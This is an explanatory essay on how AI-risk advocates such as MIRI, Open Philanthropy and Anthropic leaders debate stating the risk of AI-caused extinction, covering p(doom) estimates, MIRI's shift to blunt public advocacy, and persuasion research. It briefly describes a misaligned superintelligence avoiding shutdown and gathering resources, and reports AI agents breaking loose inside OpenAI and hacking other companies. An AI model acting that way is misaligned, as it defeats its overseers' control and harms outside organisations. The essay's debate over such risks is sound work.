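# Tempered or Blunt: How Advocates State the Risk of Human Extinction from AI

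## What are advocates disagreeing about?

Many researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could cause human extinction. Their main argument is based on how companies make these systems. Engineers train an AI on data and reward the behaviour they want, rather than specifying its aims directly, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims it ends up with. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. If a company builds it this way and its aims conflict with human survival, people may be unable to stop it, because avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would help it achieve almost any goal. People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "doom" is a catch-all term that also covers attackers who use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

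The worry is common in the field but far from universal. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those who responded, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example. By contrast, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives the estimate of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as "less likely than an asteroid".

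In May 2023, several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). People who agree with that statement have argued ever since about how to present the risk to everyone else. Some favour tempering, which means saying less than one believes about the size, nature or urgency of the risk, in order to get a hearing or keep influence. Others favour blunt candor, which means plainly stating one's full estimate of the risk and one's main concern.

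A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a 25% credence that AI will cause human extinction thinks it is about as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack. The number is a judgement, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Researchers half-jokingly call their credence in an AI catastrophe p(doom).

The case for tempering relies on the Overton window, the range of positions people can hold in public without losing standing. Joseph Overton, a policy analyst, developed the idea in the 1990s. The window moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that for years the claim that AI could cause extinction lay mostly outside it. Advocates who take the window as given temper their message to fit it, while those who think plain speech moves the window state the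 risk bluntly.

### The parties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, is the best-known advocate of stating the risk bluntly. Since 2024 it has prioritised arguing publicly for a worldwide halt over its older technical research. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. Two campaign groups take a similar approach. ControlAI, which began in London, briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, and PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests for an international pause.

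When critics at MIRI complain that others temper their warnings, they usually mean Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, or Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety work. Effective altruists try to work out where money or a career does the most good. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it builds the technology it warns about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay in January 2026 on what he called the "real danger" that superhuman AI will do civilization-level damage. The two parties overlap. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and once ran it, joined Anthropic in 2025, and his wife is the company's president.

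### Five things a speaker can soften

Advocates who argue about "toning it down" often confuse choices that have little to do with one another. For example, a speaker might state her view bluntly: "I think there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years, and governments should ban superintelligence worldwide."

She can lower only the stated probability: "There is a small chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years, and governments should ban superintelligence." Or she can keep the number but describe the outcome vaguely: "There is a 30% chance that AI badly disrupts society within twenty years, and governments should ban superintelligence." The second change is easy to miss, because a precise figure sounds candid even when listeners don't know what it measures.

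Blunt candor concerns content and does not require a rude tone. An advocate who says "I know how this sounds, and I may be wrong, but my honest estimate is 30% that AI kills everyone within twenty years, and I would ask governments to ban superintelligence" is speaking gently without weakening the estimate or the request. Amodei did something close to this in a July 2023 interview covered by Fortune (2023), when he advised people not to "freak out" about long-term existential risk and also put the chance of things going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%".

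An advocate can also soften the policy ask, the measure she requests, without changing her claim about the risk: "There is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years, so companies should have to publish their safety tests." A listener may wonder whether she believes the claim when she asks for so little, but she may simply think that a reporting duty is the most a legislature will pass this year.

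Finally, she can stay silent. She testifies for an hour about job losses and faked videos, nobody asks about extinction, and she does not bring it up. Everything she says is accurate, and she would have answered 30% if asked. The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to address this habit. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short statement would help. Their own statement is a mixed case, since it names the worst outcome outright but gives no probability and asks only that the risk be made a priority.

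### The numbers people have given

Stated probabilities range from near zero to near certainty. The table's wording for Legg, Bengio, Christiano, Krakovna and Hendrycks comes from *If Anyone Builds It*.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction from badly made AI, within a year of roughly human-level AI |
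| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Paul Christiano, former head of alignment at OpenAI | 2023 | 20% and 46% | Most humans die; humanity irreversibly spoils its future (each within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete) |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Krakovna's own death from AI before 2100 |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Above 80% | "p(doom)", with no outcome specified |
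| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 2023 | Above 90% | Human extinction, on another writer's reading of his views |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2023 and 2025 | About 50% | See below |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | The "existential threat", after allowing for other people's opinions |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |

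Several of these figures look different at their source. Newspapers repeat Hinton's most often, usually as a flat 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Lichtenberg links it to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave the lower range because other people he knew thought the risk was smaller. The range therefore combines his view with theirs.

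Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, left less room for doubt because he wrote his figure himself and specified the outcome and the time span, in a post on X that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduced. But he gave only a minimum of 10%, so his actual estimate could be 12% or 60%.

On stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), a term he said he hates and which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei answered a looser question, giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* restated the 25% more specifically, as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)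 had already put Amodei's p(doom) at 10% to 25%, defining the term as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

Karnofsky's 50% is the hardest to pin down. In August 2022 he wrote only that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% if transformative AI arrives soon. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed the 50% figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, but marked it as an answer to "a somewhat related question". The episode summary of 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, gives "roughly 50/50 odds on things going well even if we remain reckless". In the interview itself, Karnofsky says that we will "probably get a happy ending" even if we do a horrible job, which sounds somewhat better than even.

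The figure above 90% for MIRI is Alexander's impression of what Yudkowsky "seems to think". *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the figure of 99.999% that Hinton had attributed to Yudkowsky, calling that much confidence insane, and objects to giving any single number for p(doom).

### Why the numbers do not line up

Christiano's estimates show how much a risk figure can vary with the outcome being measured, even when the person's view hasn't changed. Alexander's list gives his estimate as 10% to 20%, while PauseAI's list gives 50% once human-level AI arrives. In April 2023 he published estimates of a 22% chance of AI takeover, a further 9% chance that most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity ruins its prospects in another way, such as a permanent dystopia. These add up to 46%. He expected most people to die in only half of the takeover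 cases, so his figure for mass death was 11% plus 9%, or 20%. A journalist could defend reporting either 20% or 46% as his p(doom).

Time spans differ just as much. Hubinger's covers a decade, Krakovna's runs to the end of the century, and Legg's begins at an event that had not yet happened.

Estimates also differ in their conditions, and this difference matters most for the dispute with MIRI. Its book claims that *if* anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. The overall chance of extinction by that route is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance of death if they do. A person who thinks superintelligence would kill us with 95% probability, but sees a 50% chance that governments prevent it, arrives at 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. Another, who is sure that somebody will build it and thinks we would have a 50% chance of surviving, arrives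 at 50%. Their p(doom) is nearly the same, but they should want quite different things from a government. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's site that a high number can mean that the world cannot prevent disaster, or that it can and won't. Listeners who assume the first meaning when the speaker intends the second may stop trying to prevent an avoidable disaster.

Even a well-defined number means different things to different audiences. Axios observes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

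### Sounding mild and believing less

For these reasons, it is hard to tell from a mild statement alone whether the speaker has tempered their view or is just less worried than the critic.

In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy of coordinating to play down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist. Alexander replied that Karnofsky and Amodei had said many times in public that the danger was grave. They had not said that every plan short of a pause is hopeless, he said, because they do not believe it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and knows many of the people concerned, also thought Bensinger had misread them. He said Amodei "genuinely thinks" the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI whose own aims have gone wrong, is below 5%.

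If that is right, at least 20 of Amodei's 25 percentage points must come from other things, such as people misusing AI or seizing power with it. His public figure would then be candid, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the chance that a rogue AI kills everyone. Shlegeris's number is second-hand, though, so it should carry less weight than a figure from Amodei himself.

Karnofsky's stated reasons are about AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he distinguishes an AI that is misaligned, meaning it has some goals its makers did not intend, from one that is also bent on seizing power. He thinks developers may get a great deal of useful safety research from roughly human-level systems of the first kind before anyone builds superintelligence. He says he has tried hard to understand Yudkowsky's contrary view and failed. He still rates how humanity is conducting itself at close to zero out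 of ten.

Some people do soften what they say about the risk in public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. His post, which Axios quoted, named nobody. Shlegeris also grants that some effective altruists equivocate, though he thinks the Open Philanthropy group does so less than many. His complaint against Amodei is that the low estimate itself is indefensible on the merits, which more candor would not correct.

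## How did MIRI come to give up caution?

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about superintelligence sooner. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral, but within about three years he decided this was wrong. MIRI then turned to alignment, the problem of building an AI whose aims match human values, and for most of the next two decades it talked to people who might help solve it. Yudkowsky wrote the essays that gave rise to the web forum LessWrong. The institute ran workshops on the mathematics of alignment and, from 2017, also tried research that involved more engineering.

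In December 2020 Soares wrote that this research push had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Both men published these judgements, so MIRI was open about its pessimism, though few people outside the field read its work. Before 2023 MIRI was cautious mostly about whom it addressed, while effective altruists more often softened the message itself.

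### A careful vocabulary

For years many effective altruists believed that advanced AI might end humanity, but they worried that saying so plainly would sound alarmist and make officials laugh. They discussed this openly among themselves, and senior people in the movement talked about how to shift the Overton window. In public they stressed near-term harms, used technical language about alignment, and tried to win the respect of machine-learning researchers before making stronger claims.

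They also talked about "global catastrophic risk", a term that covers disasters far short of extinction, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, from which civilization would probably recover. At least one researcher who took part in these discussions has since admitted to blurring this with extinction risk. Another advocate remembers a member of the movement advising them to stay away from an event with British policymakers because their views sounded a little too crazy.

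However, effective altruists disagreed sharply about how likely an AI catastrophe was, and outsiders could not easily see this. Someone who wrote about global catastrophes in 2019 may have been tempering a fear of extinction, or may have meant exactly what they wrote.

The caution also suited the plan that most people in AI safety had at the time. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 they saw little hope of a global pause and prepared for companies to race to superintelligence whatever anyone said. Survival would then depend on the leading companies taking alignment seriously and using any lead over less careful rivals for safety research. An advocate who expects such a race needs to persuade researchers and executives, so she could lose a great deal if researchers decide she is a crank, but loses little if the public never hears about extinction.

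### 2023

ChatGPT got the general public interested in AI within months, and the models behind it impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023. In March he published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" in TIME magazine. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, enforced by an international agreement, on new large training runs, the computations that produce a new model. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

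When a reporter brought the article up at a White House press briefing, people laughed. Cautious advocates had spent years trying to avoid that reaction. The laughter did Yudkowsky little harm because he was not trying to stay on good terms with officials, but an analyst at a Washington think tank who had written the same article might have lost much of their access.

The one-sentence extinction statement followed in May, and its signers made it hard to laugh at. The Center for AI Safety collected names from well outside computing, including a former president of Estonia, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an Apollo 9 astronaut. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's online introduction to the subject, points out that the three most cited living AI scientists all signed. Some people in AI safety welcomed the statement because it might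 end years of keeping quiet for fear of seeming crazy. Anyone who raised extinction at a meeting could now cite hundreds of eminent signers, who could not easily retract their support.

Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended one of the US Senate's private forums on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom) while senators and their staff took notes. In a written statement for the forum, Bourgon called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He also wrote that present-day systems posed no existential threat.

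The Overton window moved after a company released a popular product, which makes it difficult to credit anyone's communications strategy for the change. Years of groundwork may have helped, since eminent scientists were ready to sign, and Yudkowsky's article may have helped too. But we can't know how 2023 would have gone without one or the other.

### The new mission

In a January 2024 mission update by Bourgon, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of reckless hands.

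MIRI gave two reasons for the change. First, it had lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, was nine years away. Second, the public and policymakers had reacted to the idea of extinction more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan even less likely to work.

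MIRI endorsed candor fairly mildly in this document, describing honest communication as a way to bring important ideas into the Overton window and as something that "tends to be a good default". At this stage MIRI treated candor as a means to a policy, and still hoped to shift the window by working within it.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new order of priorities. In a note to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. She wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the labs. She expected more from those people over the next one to three years than from new regulation.

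A commenter on the update raised a different objection. The commenter put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at 50% as well, for a total of 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Doom here included the loss of most of the future's value as well as extinction. The commenter thought this was more than enough to justify a pause, but that MIRI still seemed overconfident about how hard alignment is. The commenter worried that if researchers then made progress on alignment, or appeared to, MIRI could lose its credibility and discredit everyone else who wanted a pause. Another participant replied that MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

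### Declining to be diplomatic

In May 2024 MIRI published a much more combative communications strategy. Its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, meaning work on the most advanced systems. MIRI now wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

Policymakers usually build coalitions to pass legislation by making concessions to one another. This works well enough for a tax rate, because someone who wanted a ten-point cut may be satisfied with five. MIRI thinks a ban on superintelligence cannot be split in the same way, since an agreement that lets one company or country continue may still lead to everyone's death. It therefore wanted officials to understand that the technology would kill them and their children, so that they would refuse to compromise on the ban.

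MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Many of them cannot judge the technical claims, so MIRI also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly those with a background in national security. It hoped that public demand would push elected politicians to act. It did not expect to convince most of the people whom governments recognise as AI experts and did not think it had to. But it planned to keep arguing with highly technical readers, because only they could hold its reasoning to a high standard.

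Over the previous year, several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. They advised MIRI to stay well inside the Overton window, build up credibility, and avoid losing any of it by being weird. MIRI thought the advice was well meant but rejected it.

MIRI gave up caution partly because many other groups already took the pragmatic approach. It claimed that many of those groups' staff privately agreed with it but gave the public a "watered-down version", which left room for an organisation that would state that view in full. MIRI also believed that audiences had grown numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it was asking for something so drastic that it thought only the full message would persuade anyone to do it.

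These reasons partly conflict. If the problem is that too few groups speak bluntly, cautious groups can carry on as they are, and even a firm believer in tempering might welcome the division of labour. But if pragmatic talk cannot bring about a shutdown, any cautious group that wants one is wasting its time. MIRI also had little evidence about how audiences respond. It admitted that the effects of op-eds, podcasts and interviews were hard to measure, and in its plans for 2026 it was still hoping to hire someone to find out which arguments and kinds of communication work.

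MIRI expected its bluntness to do it some harm. It wrote that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while, but that its reputation for straight talk would survive.

Even this strategy included a smaller request, though MIRI did not soften its claim about the risk. While it prepared the ground for a shutdown, MIRI asked governments and labs to install an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the working procedures that would let them halt dangerous AI development if they later chose to. An official who doubts that AI will kill everyone could still agree to that.

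### The book

The strategy mentioned plans for "a short, powerful book for general audiences", with an online reference for the nuance that would not fit. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and wrote that they did not mean the title as hyperbole.

The book reached number seven on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction. A blunt title can therefore sell, but the rankings don't measure how many buyers changed their minds. By December 2025 MIRI had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it had earned from it, and said that the aim had always been to raise an alarm. MIRI thought it too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, though it reported that strangers and policymakers now seemed more aware of the danger.

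In 2024 MIRI said that it was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, partly because he was already short of time and energy, and that it would like someone else as a spokesperson. Yet its biggest project after that was a book with his name on the cover. By the end of 2025, however, Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers were handling most of the contact with policymakers.

The budget had changed as well. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and ran its first fundraiser in six years. For 2026 it expected to spend about $8 million: $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. The research budget covers most of its governance work, and only a small amount of technical alignment work continues.

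### MIRI in 2026

MIRI had planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences. It also wanted to respond faster to the news. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and listed appearances by Soares at a CNBC summit for chief executives and by Bourgon on Fox News. On the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 e-book copies in a post of the same name. They also recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI over the summer and gone on to hack other companies.

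That autumn Aaron Scher, one of the governance researchers, wrote a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI. In it, Scher noted that MIRI had been warning about extinction for over two decades and that people in policy had only recently become aware of the danger.

MIRI's demand has not softened since 2024. It calls stopping all AI development until someone solves alignment "the only reasonable response". Its descriptions of the risk vary more than its reputation suggests. On one page it calls extinction both "the default outcome" and "a live possibility", and someone who put the probability at 5% could use the second phrase. MIRI opens a 2026 post about an international agreement by saying that the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods is "catastrophe", which is vaguer than the book's title. MIRI's view is clear to anyone who reads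 further, but a journalist who quoted only those lines would make it sound quite moderate.

### What MIRI kept

MIRI's strategy documents contain no policy on manners. The advice it rejected was mostly about what to say, such as to stay inside the Overton window and avoid anything weird. It called the people who urged caution well-intentioned, and in late 2025 it wanted to hire someone to manage its relationships with neighbouring organisations and AI labs' safety teams. Some critics still find its leaders abrasive. One complained in a comment on its December 2025 fundraising appeal that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI react to disagreement with anger, and doubted that such people could be effective advocates.

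MIRI also kept its original hope that people will build smarter-than-human AI once they know how to do it safely, and it still thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built it. It left street protests to other groups, although some of its staff join protests in their own time.

MIRI had also long feared that publishing some of its ideas could bring superintelligence nearer, so years before it turned to the public, it decided to keep its research closed by default. MIRI can keep its research secret and still be blunt about the risk, because a warning that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't help an engineer build it. But the secrecy makes MIRI harder to assess. In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, one reader wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and spending, and thought that withholding so much work was a poor way to ask the public for money. A MIRI employee explained the policy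 in reply and thought that outsiders overestimate how much MIRI has withheld, but did not say whether the policy still holds.

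## Why state one's full credence?

In 2024 MIRI explained why it should be blunt. Its leaders and others have since argued that almost anyone who fears extinction from AI should be blunt too, even people whose jobs depend on getting along with officials. They appeal partly to honesty, but they also say that plain speech works better, and research on persuasion is relevant to that claim.

### Listeners take their cue from the speaker

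Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who fear AI are often embarrassed to say so, and that their listeners notice. Listeners tend to treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to reply seriously if she presents the risk as a serious danger that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also acknowledge. Soares suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners would react badly. Some may have raised the danger once, apologetically, and blamed the poor response on the message instead of the way they delivered it.

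He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry and could start in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks a mild request makes a grave warning look suspicious. Listeners who hear that AI may kill everyone, and then that companies should file an annual report, may look for another motive. He thinks this happened with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. He cites the praise his book received as a sign that blunt warnings work better.

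In the discussion below the essay, Soares gave examples of sentences he considers courageous and cowardly. In paraphrase, they pair up roughly like this:

| Courageous | Cowardly, if the speaker thinks the danger is large |
|---|---|
| I think the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity shouldn't be in it. | We can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. |
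| I don't mean a tiny risk. I think this is what will most likely kill you. | Even if you think the chance is very small, the stakes are so high that it deserves attention. |
| I think nobody should be allowed to race to superintelligence. I'm building it because I expect to do it better than the next company, but ideally governments would shut us all down. | In a few unlikely cases these companies endanger civilization, and they should manage those tail risks. |

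The sentences on the right are cowardly only because of what the speaker believes; someone whose main worry is bioweapons can say the first with a clear conscience. Soares's test is whether the speaker has said what she thinks the main problem is and how bad she thinks it is. Even someone who thinks the risk is low because she expects humanity to change course should say that humanity is now heading for disaster.

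Courage in Soares's sense, like blunt candor, concerns content, not tone, so a courageous speaker can still tell a senator that he needn't agree and work with him on whatever they have in common. One reader noticed that the courageous examples are all in the first person, while the cowardly ones press the listener to agree. If the first person is part of what makes the courageous examples appealing, a cautious speaker could use it too, without making the bolder claims.

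Another reader thought courage also required calling the people who build AI evil. In the long quarrel that followed, someone brought up Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had pre-ordered Soares's book, said such comparisons gave no reason to talk to the people making them. Soares asked everyone to avoid the subject.

Psychologists have found some evidence that confidence persuades. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials one student had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Each student's pay depended on both partners' choices. Students with the better evidence were more confident, and their partners tended to follow them. The effect was much larger when the researchers used geometric shapes instead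 of faces. It was about as strong over instant messages as face to face, so it seems to depend more on words than on tone or expression. Voice may still matter, though. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* cites research in which listeners judged a speaker's intelligence and expertise partly by how confident the speaker sounded.

But the students knew that they had a common interest. Pulford and colleagues would expect no such effect from a confident used-car dealer. Likewise, a senator who suspects that AI regulation is a scheme to protect large companies may hear a confident warning as a sales pitch. Pulford and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which people trusted confident advisers until feedback showed that the advisers were overconfident. An advocate who confidently names the year superintelligence will arrive risks losing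 trust in the same way. And none of the students had to admit to a belief that might sound mad, so we can learn little about shame from the experiments.

Buck Shlegeris agrees with Soares that people shouldn't sound ashamed of what they think. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes him for an idiot, and may not feel free to say "that's not obvious to me, why do you think so?" Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, for example by presenting "AI is a huge deal" as a simpler point than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

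Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. He was thinking of people who have argued for so long about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they convey only uncertainty when an official asks. They forget to mention that both camps believe companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that this happens much.

Stating one's full credence doesn't commit anyone to asking for a halt. Another participant, writing from the 25% camp, could not honestly just say "this should stop", because a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. The participant compared this to Iran, where leftists were right, in a sense, that the Shah's regime should end, but much depended on how it ended. When a reader objected that people with this view often forget to add that they would stop if they could, the participant agreed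 and promised to say so more often.

Soares has less evidence for his claim that mild requests arouse suspicion. MIRI itself asked for an "off-switch" as well as a shutdown, and presumably avoided suspicion by being open about wanting both.

An organiser at PauseAI offered better support for a related claim, that milder concerns are often no easier to win support for. The organiser had hoped to recruit people who disliked AI for other reasons and persuade them to care about extinction risk later, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. A Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction risk in everything it does. This is one group's experience, without a comparison, and PauseAI may have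 been bad at campaigning on copyright.

### Experts who manage their words

In spring 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, argued on X that society works out what is true partly because people regularly blurt out what they think, or have motives simple enough for others to allow for, as a salesman does. When many of the specialists on a subject instead choose their words to serve a complicated plan for gaining influence, he argued, outsiders can't take them at their word and don't know how much to correct what they say.

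Understating one's estimate in public can mislead specialists as well. Suppose six researchers each privately put the risk at 30%, but five of them say 5% in public. The sixth wants to be modest, so she averages her own figure with the five she has heard and arrives at about 9%, which she then sincerely repeats to others.

Bensinger accused Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of several bad habits, including playing down their concerns. He also said they refused to speculate about dangers that nobody could yet see in the data. And he said they assumed that alignment would work until someone proved otherwise, yet assumed that governments could not coordinate until someone proved they could. These last two habits are not tempering, since a person who has them may badly underestimate the risk while saying exactly what she believes.

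His case against Anthropic is more specific. Bensinger accepts that Amodei has said alarming things, but wants to judge the company by its average statement, weighted by how hard it tries to make people notice. By that standard, a frank passage deep in Amodei's long January essay counts for little beside many cheerful product announcements. Amodei's 25% also counts for little, since he gave it only when an interviewer asked, and Bensinger thinks few people outside the field know what "really, really badly" means. He also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although Amodei expects very powerful AI soon. Bensinger's standard seems reasonable for a company that says it wants to wake people up. But he gives examples rather than a count, and almost any company that advertises its products would do badly by that standard.

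The charge poorly fits at least one person at Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI governance grants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that since 2010 his independent impression, meaning the view he reaches from the arguments alone, has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions, "probably everyone dies" or ends up severely disempowered. His all-things-considered view, which also weighs other people's opinions and comparable cases, is more agnostic. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how confident anyone can be about a technology that nobody understands well, and much less about what is socially acceptable to say.

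Muehlhauser's hedging appears sincere. Still, an official who heard only his agnostic view would not learn that a grantmaker at a major foundation finds the case for "probably everyone dies" persuasive. He wants people who expect that outcome to argue for their view loudly and repeatedly, because he considers the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also says that most of the concrete progress so far, such as export controls on chips, has come from dozens of people working for years mostly out of sight.

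After Shlegeris and others objected, Bensinger apologised for how he had framed the charge, calling his description of the group "needlessly confusing and sloppy". He had mixed up the present views of Amodei and a few others with widespread habits that he traced to decisions effective altruist leaders made years ago, and had put sarcastic criticisms into what looked like a summary of their opinions. He was also sorry to have seemed to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy. But he did not withdraw his criticism of Anthropic, and he still thought that a culture of caginess had damaged public discussion of AI risk. He was unsure how to divide the blame for this, some of which might belong to MIRI's own circle.

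Bensinger also misread Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. This is more awkward for his argument because MacAskill had stated his concern openly. In a short review of MIRI's book, MacAskill called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger took him to be fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris told Bensinger that, as far as he knew, MacAskill put the chance of takeover at about 5% and thought the companies reckless. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine". If a professional communicator can misjudge an expert this open about his concern, candor alone won't tell the public what experts think. A number might have helped, though, since "enormously important" could describe a risk of 5% or 50%.

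### Can anyone steer the Overton window?

In April 2026, David Manheim addressed Bensinger's complaint. Manheim, a researcher who has heard senior effective altruists discuss how to shift the Overton window, asked whether tempering could work rather than whether it was ethical.

An advocate might say this year that AI could disrupt elections so that in three years she can say it could kill everyone. She has to predict how her audience will take the first claim, how journalists will retell it, how her opponents will use the retelling, and what officials will conclude about her and her allies. All these people react to one another, and many have plans of their own. Manheim compares this with financial markets, where prices move but most people can't profit by predicting the moves from broad stories about the economy. He thinks advocates overrate their chances because they remember the few campaigns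 that seem to have moved opinion and never hear about the clever framing that had no effect. He does discuss one prominent failure, the slogan "Defund the Police".

He is especially suspicious of people who say "not yet". An advocate waiting for a better moment can always say that it hasn't come. She never finds out what would have happened if she had spoken, so she can't learn that she was wrong to wait, and she may mistake fear for prudence. She could guard against this a little by writing down in advance what would make her speak.

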